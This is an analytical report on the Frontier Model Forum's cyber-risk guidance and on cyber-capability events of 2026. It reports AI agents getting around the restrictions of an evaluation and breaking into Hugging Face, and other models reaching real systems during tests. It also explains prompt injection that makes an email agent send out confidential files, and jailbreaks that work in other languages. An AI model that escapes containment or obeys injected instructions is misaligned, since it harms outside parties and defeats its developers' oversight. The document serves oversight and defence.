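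A bigger gap is in uplift studies, which appear in only two of the appendix's 44 entries for public documents that describe or report cyber tests. Both are from Meta's work in 2024, one in the paper on its Llama 3 models and the other in a benchmark suite called CyberSecEval 3. This list is also incomplete, but it suggests that companies rarely measure directly whether a model helps non-experts, even though that is one of the two thresholds the Forum says they agree on. They mostly test what a model can do alone and infer how much it would help a person.

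### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum concluded that no single test is likely to settle the matter. Companies should gather evidence from several tests and judge it as a whole, although nobody yet knows exactly which combination is enough. The Forum did name five abilities as strong indicators, if a model performs them significantly better than other available resources:

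1. Helping to plan an attack, for instance by collecting information on a target.
2. Finding a new zero-day exploit, alone or with a person.
3. Developing complex malware, alone or with a person.
4. Gaining greater access inside a system, alone or with a person.
5. Attacking a hardened target from start to finish without human help.

These abilities are far from equal. The first is close to Microsoft's Low level, which covers a model that gathers public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. The fifth is close to OpenAI's Critical level. The Forum warned against viewing any of them in isolation but didn't say whether some should count for more, so a company could reasonably treat the first as routine and the fifth as decisive.

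The Forum recommended looking for these abilities with bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model can do the specific things that experts think stand between an attacker and severe harm. In its April 2025 report, the Forum placed them in the middle of a sequence. A company first compares a new model with older ones on benchmarks, which can take days. If the new model seems much stronger, testers spend up to a couple of weeks on bottlenecks. If the model can overcome them all, testers may simulate much of an attack. The method depends on which bottlenecks the experts choose, since a model that fails the chosen test might still help an attacker in a way nobody tested.

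### Safeguards

The cyber report uses the five types of safeguard from *Frontier Mitigations*, and the Frontier Model Forum expected companies to layer several of them.

- **Limiting capabilities** means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. A developer might remove detailed descriptions of attack methods from the training data. However, defenders need much of the same knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum warned in June 2025 that removing all of it would severely reduce a model's usefulness for legitimate security work.
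- **Training behaviour** means teaching the model how to respond, using examples and feedback from people or other AI systems. It might learn to refuse a request for ransomware but still explain how to protect a network against it. This changes the model's answers without removing the underlying ability.
- **Detection** means checking requests and answers automatically, and watching how accounts behave over time. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text, could estimate whether someone wants working attack code or a lesson in security. Intent is very hard to judge from a request alone, so the developer may also need to know who is asking and what system they are working on.
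- **Access control** decides who may use the model and which abilities they get. A company could release a model first to vetted security professionals, then gradually to others. Smaller organisations may lack the staff or money to pass the vetting, and so lose a tool that would help them defend themselves.
- **Helping outside defenders** includes sharing threat information and building defensive tools. Some developers also give trusted partners extra capabilities, for example to simulate an attack on a water treatment plant and improve its security. It is difficult to establish who deserves that trust, and people's affiliations change.

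Developers then have to check that the safeguards work. Testing each safeguard separately shows where a fault lies, while testing them together is more realistic and can reveal problems that arise only when they interact. A company's own staff know the system best but may share the company's blind spots, so the Forum saw value in outside testers who have examined several firms' models. It also wanted monitoring to continue after release because safeguards can become less effective as attackers adapt.

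The Forum gave no success rates for any safeguard, and said that many need more research to establish how well they work. A developer can therefore learn the options from its list, but will get little help choosing between them.

### What the Forum left open

The Frontier Model Forum chose not to prescribe a combination of safeguards, because the right one depends on the model and how its developer releases it. That is reasonable up to a point, since a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control access the way a company running its model on its own servers can. But the Forum could have proposed minimum safeguards for each kind of release. Without them, two companies could both follow the report, find the same dangerous ability and protect the public to very different degrees.

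The report also set no common threshold. Its side-by-side comparison of the six wordings is useful, because readers would otherwise have to find them in six long policies. But if two companies tell a regulator that their models are below High, the regulator can't assume that they mean the same thing. The Forum said that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires input from security experts, policymakers and others outside the companies, but it did not propose a way to get that input.

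The report is weakest on highly skilled attackers. The Forum acknowledged that most frameworks concentrate on novices, although state-backed groups could do the most harm. It suggested that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may give more weight to international norms. The second point is hard to accept, because the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, one of the Forum's own examples of a catastrophic attack. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception to the focus on novices, since it covers an expert attacker with ample resources. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also considers state and non-state attackers and distinguishes between high and low skill.

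A skilled attacker might also try to steal a model and remove its safeguards, but the cyber report excludes measures to protect the model itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with theft separately. The update, published in April, left the cyber threshold unchanged but recommended stronger security for any model that crosses it, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Google acknowledged that state attackers might want such a model too, but judged that even higher security was probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and changes in society's behaviour could limit the damage from a theft.

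## Stronger models and the Forum's response, April–December 2026

In April 2026, less than two months after the Forum published its cyber report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Through Project Glasswing, technology vendors could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software.

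Glasswing combined access control and help for outside defenders, two of the safeguards in the Forum's report. The Forum had not suggested when a company should withhold a model altogether, so Anthropic had no industry rule to follow.

The UK's AI Security Institute soon tested Mythos Preview and found that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's weakly defended cyber range.

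A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but perhaps a short one. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 cyber tests, the best open models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The institute later compared abilities up to February 2026 and found that the gap had narrowed. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would also catch up with Mythos Preview.

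### Meserole's testimony to Congress

On June 4, 2026, Chris Meserole testified before the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), made three main points: the new cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend, they posed credible risks to critical infrastructure, and companies and governments could do a lot about those risks.

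On the second point, Meserole said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, and that less skilled criminals had sold ransomware they wrote with AI. He was most concerned about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may not have bothered with them before, but automation means attacking them takes less effort. He also thought adversarial distillation made all these threats worse.

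The threat was real, but by September it had not produced the wave of attacks some feared. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The title refers to a warning from an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

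Meserole made proposals in four areas, starting with defence. He wanted defenders to get advanced abilities before attackers do. Defenders could use AI to find and patch flaws, sort security alerts and write safer code. He gave Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples. Such programmes mostly reach small water companies indirectly, through fixes to the software they buy, and the fixes help only if they are installed.

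He advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones. The existing channels include the Forum's agreement, the companies' voluntary arrangements with the US government, and the groups through which industries such as banking exchange warnings. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share. In a footnote in the PDF version, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he wrote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

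Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but this advice clearly favours the Forum's own channel. It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that policymakers knew too little about the trend in cyber abilities. The channel had been open for more than a year by then, but it could not have informed policymakers because only members have access.

He recommended that standards build on ordinary security practice and that the work to standardise frontier AI frameworks continue. He wanted evaluations to include harder benchmarks, tests based on realistic attacks, and a wider mix of methods, including uplift studies. He warned that many models now score so highly on public cyber benchmarks that the results are no longer very informative.

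That warning applies to Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the only two benchmarks in the Forum's February report that more than one company cited. By June, Mythos had completed every task in Cybench, as Meserole noted, and OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

### Whether the new abilities were on trend

Meserole's first point matters a lot because it affects when companies need safeguards. They can schedule safeguards by forecast if progress in hacking ability is predictable, but they need them ready early if progress can run well ahead of the forecast.

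Meserole's main evidence was an early 2025 forecast by a team of AI security researchers, who predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, then about 60%, would reach 87% in early 2026. He noted that the leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and that Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos, a score he called only slightly above the projection.

The same figures can support the opposite reading. Leading models were about seven points below the forecast in early 2026, and then Mythos was six points above it. Differences also matter more near the top of a scale. The forecast implied that 13% of the problems would remain unsolved, and Mythos left 7%, roughly half as many. In Meserole's favour, Mythos came out a few months after the date of the forecast, so the extra time accounts for some of the excess.

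A software repair benchmark is also a poor basis for a claim about hacking. In February 2026, four months before the hearing, OpenAI had said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Meserole's other evidence was closer to hacking. In summer 2024, an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a flaw in SQLite. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. These results show that the ability existed well before Mythos, but they are weaker evidence of a steady trend, because the rise from 20 flaws to thousands in eight months was steeper than the rise from one to 20 in the year before. However, the counts depend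 on how much computing power each team used and which software it searched, so they can't settle whether the trend was steady.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in the same month as the hearing. Its review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Meserole's claim is therefore defensible for finding flaws, the subject of most of his examples, but probably wrong for exploiting them. A company that had timed its safeguards by the trend would have been about seven months late in guarding against exploitation.

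The AI Security Institute called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

### The briefs of June and July

The day before the hearing, the Forum published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. As Meserole summarised it, the brief divides agent security into four layers: the model, the harness (the software built around it), the environment the agent runs in, and the outside tools it can use.

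In an agent that handles a company's email, the model may misread an instruction, or the harness may pass it the wrong text. Such failures are hard to predict. The other two layers allow firmer controls, because a rule that stops the agent's computer from contacting unknown addresses works regardless of what the model does.

Meserole also recommended limiting what any one agent can do. The danger is greatest when an agent can access private data, read material from untrusted sources and send messages out. An attacker could then hide an instruction in an incoming email and get the agent to send back confidential files. For higher-risk uses, a company can make sure that no agent has all three abilities, although this makes the agent less useful.

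On July 7 the Forum published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Multilingual testing matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language, and a company that tests only in English would not notice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

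The most serious cyber incident involving a Forum member became public later in July. Acting without a human attacker, OpenAI agents got around the restrictions of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards to measure their abilities, TechInformed reported. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, according to Fortune (2026).

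The Forum's February guidance covers only part of this. Its threshold for autonomous attacks is relevant, since the agents broke into another company's systems without human direction. But its threat models start with a human attacker, and most of its safeguards target malicious users. Vetting customers doesn't help when the developer is the only user, and training a model to refuse doesn't help if testers have reduced its refusals. The guidance describes isolated environments for some tests, but doesn't include containment among its five types of safeguard.

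The June brief on agents is more useful here, because controls on an agent's environment and tools apply regardless of the agent's goal. The Forum published it about a month before the break-in, as general guidance on agents rather than a plan for testing dangerous models safely.

Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases, the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Including OpenAI, four of the Forum's six members had this problem, so a common standard for containing tests would be an obvious thing for the members to develop together.

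As of September 10, the Forum's list of publications included no statement on the break-in. The Forum may have played a part in private. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* gives "model autonomy" as an example of a capability of concern, so OpenAI could have used the members' channel to warn the others, but it is not publicly known whether it did. The public lessons came from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and from an independent assessment by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

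### A December test and three company thresholds

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. This time it wanted to know whether models could find their own way through a network without a planted route, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

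| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), several conditions made their task easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details. But the network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in.

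Suppose three Forum members had each built GPT-6.2 Astra and had only this result to go on. They could reach three different conclusions.

- **OpenAI** would have good reason to place the model at its Critical level. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. The wording that OpenAI published before it released GPT-6 Astra matches the version the Forum collected in January. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.
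- **Meta** could argue either way. Its January threshold described a model that automates a whole break-in at a well-protected company network. The models here started with some internal access, and a network without a security team is arguably not well protected. Meta has since published a newer framework, so the January wording may no longer apply.
- **Google** could not decide from this test alone. Its cyber threshold, which it left unchanged in April, depends on how much the model adds to expected harm. Google would have to estimate how many attackers could use the model and how often they would succeed against live defenders.

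The meaning of "hardened" is open to dispute. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, had already found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but not in "fully hardened targets". The model then solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The two testers may have set different standards for a hardened target, a term the Forum's report did not define.

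Irregular also found almost no progress in evading detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Because nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, it could not show how much this weakness would matter against a real company.

Although GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI released it in November with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users, Thesis9 reported. Anthropic, by contrast, had not released Mythos Preview to the public. Either choice is consistent with the Forum's February report, which sets no minimum safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold.

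The December result also counts against the idea that these abilities should surprise nobody. The institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Meserole was speaking about earlier models, but he expected the same trends to continue.

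### What carries the AI-Cyber label

On September 10, the Frontier Model Forum listed 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates, but its page for the AI-Cyber workstream listed only the February report. The table shows every such publication since the Forum announced the workstream that clearly bears on cyber risk or AI security, plus the method for rating jailbreaks that the Forum released in November.

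| Subject | Date | Connection to the AI-Cyber workstream |
|---|---|---|
| AI for cyber defence | November 2024 | Part of a series on AI security |
| Managing cyber risks | February 2026 | Issued jointly with the Frontier AI Frameworks workstream |
| Adversarial distillation | February 2026 | Belongs to the AI Security workstream |
| Information-sharing and incidents | May 2026 | Covers all the Forum's risk areas |
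| Security of AI agents | June 2026 | Closer in subject to AI Security |
| Multilingual evaluations | July 2026 | Covers cyber alongside CBRN risks |
| Rating jailbreaks for cyber threats | November 2026 | Part of the Forum's wider work on AI and cyber risks |

Counted strictly, the workstream has produced one publication in two years, or two with the jailbreak method, while biology has five briefs of its own. But the label is a poor measure of the Forum's interest in cyber, because five of the seven items were published between February and July 2026, when the Forum was paying more attention to it.

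The November method may be the most practical of them. Once a company releases a model with Critical abilities, its safeguards are the main thing keeping attackers from using those abilities, so the company needs to know how serious each bypass is. The Frontier Model Forum is taking public comments on the method until December 21, 2026, and will review them with its members before updating it. It also plans further work on safeguards and on ways to assess cyber abilities. There is no public sign that the workstream's staff has changed since September.

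### Coordination outside the Forum

Much of the coordination on cyber in late 2026 happened outside the Forum. On August 27, the day after publishing its report on the break-in, OpenAI joined more than 150 other organisations in signing an open letter on cyber defence. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, security companies and major banks. They asked AI developers to give defenders access to models, money and training, especially in hospitals, water utilities and local government. Meserole had proposed something similar in June, but the letter had the support of many more of the organisations that would have to do the work. TechInformed pointed out that the letter has no deadlines or binding commitments and does not specify who will pay.

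The White House has been more specific. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In October a new government task force ordered a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, and began work on a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The task force later gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Reuters named six companies that had agreed to do so, and four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Forum. The Forum does not check whether a company follows its own frontier AI framework, but outside auditors could.

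Three Forum members are planning a standards body whose work would overlap with the Forum's. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and is based on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on it did not win enough support within the administration. The new body's enforcement powers are not yet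 clear.

Anthropic and OpenAI also worked together on weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secret. They told the US government, and Hashim and colleagues reported that by December 4 the National Security Agency had responded by calling for immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards. A day later, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against new attacks. They could have warned the Forum's other four members under its agreement, but the repairs depend on governments, standards bodies and software makers that have no access to the Forum's channel.
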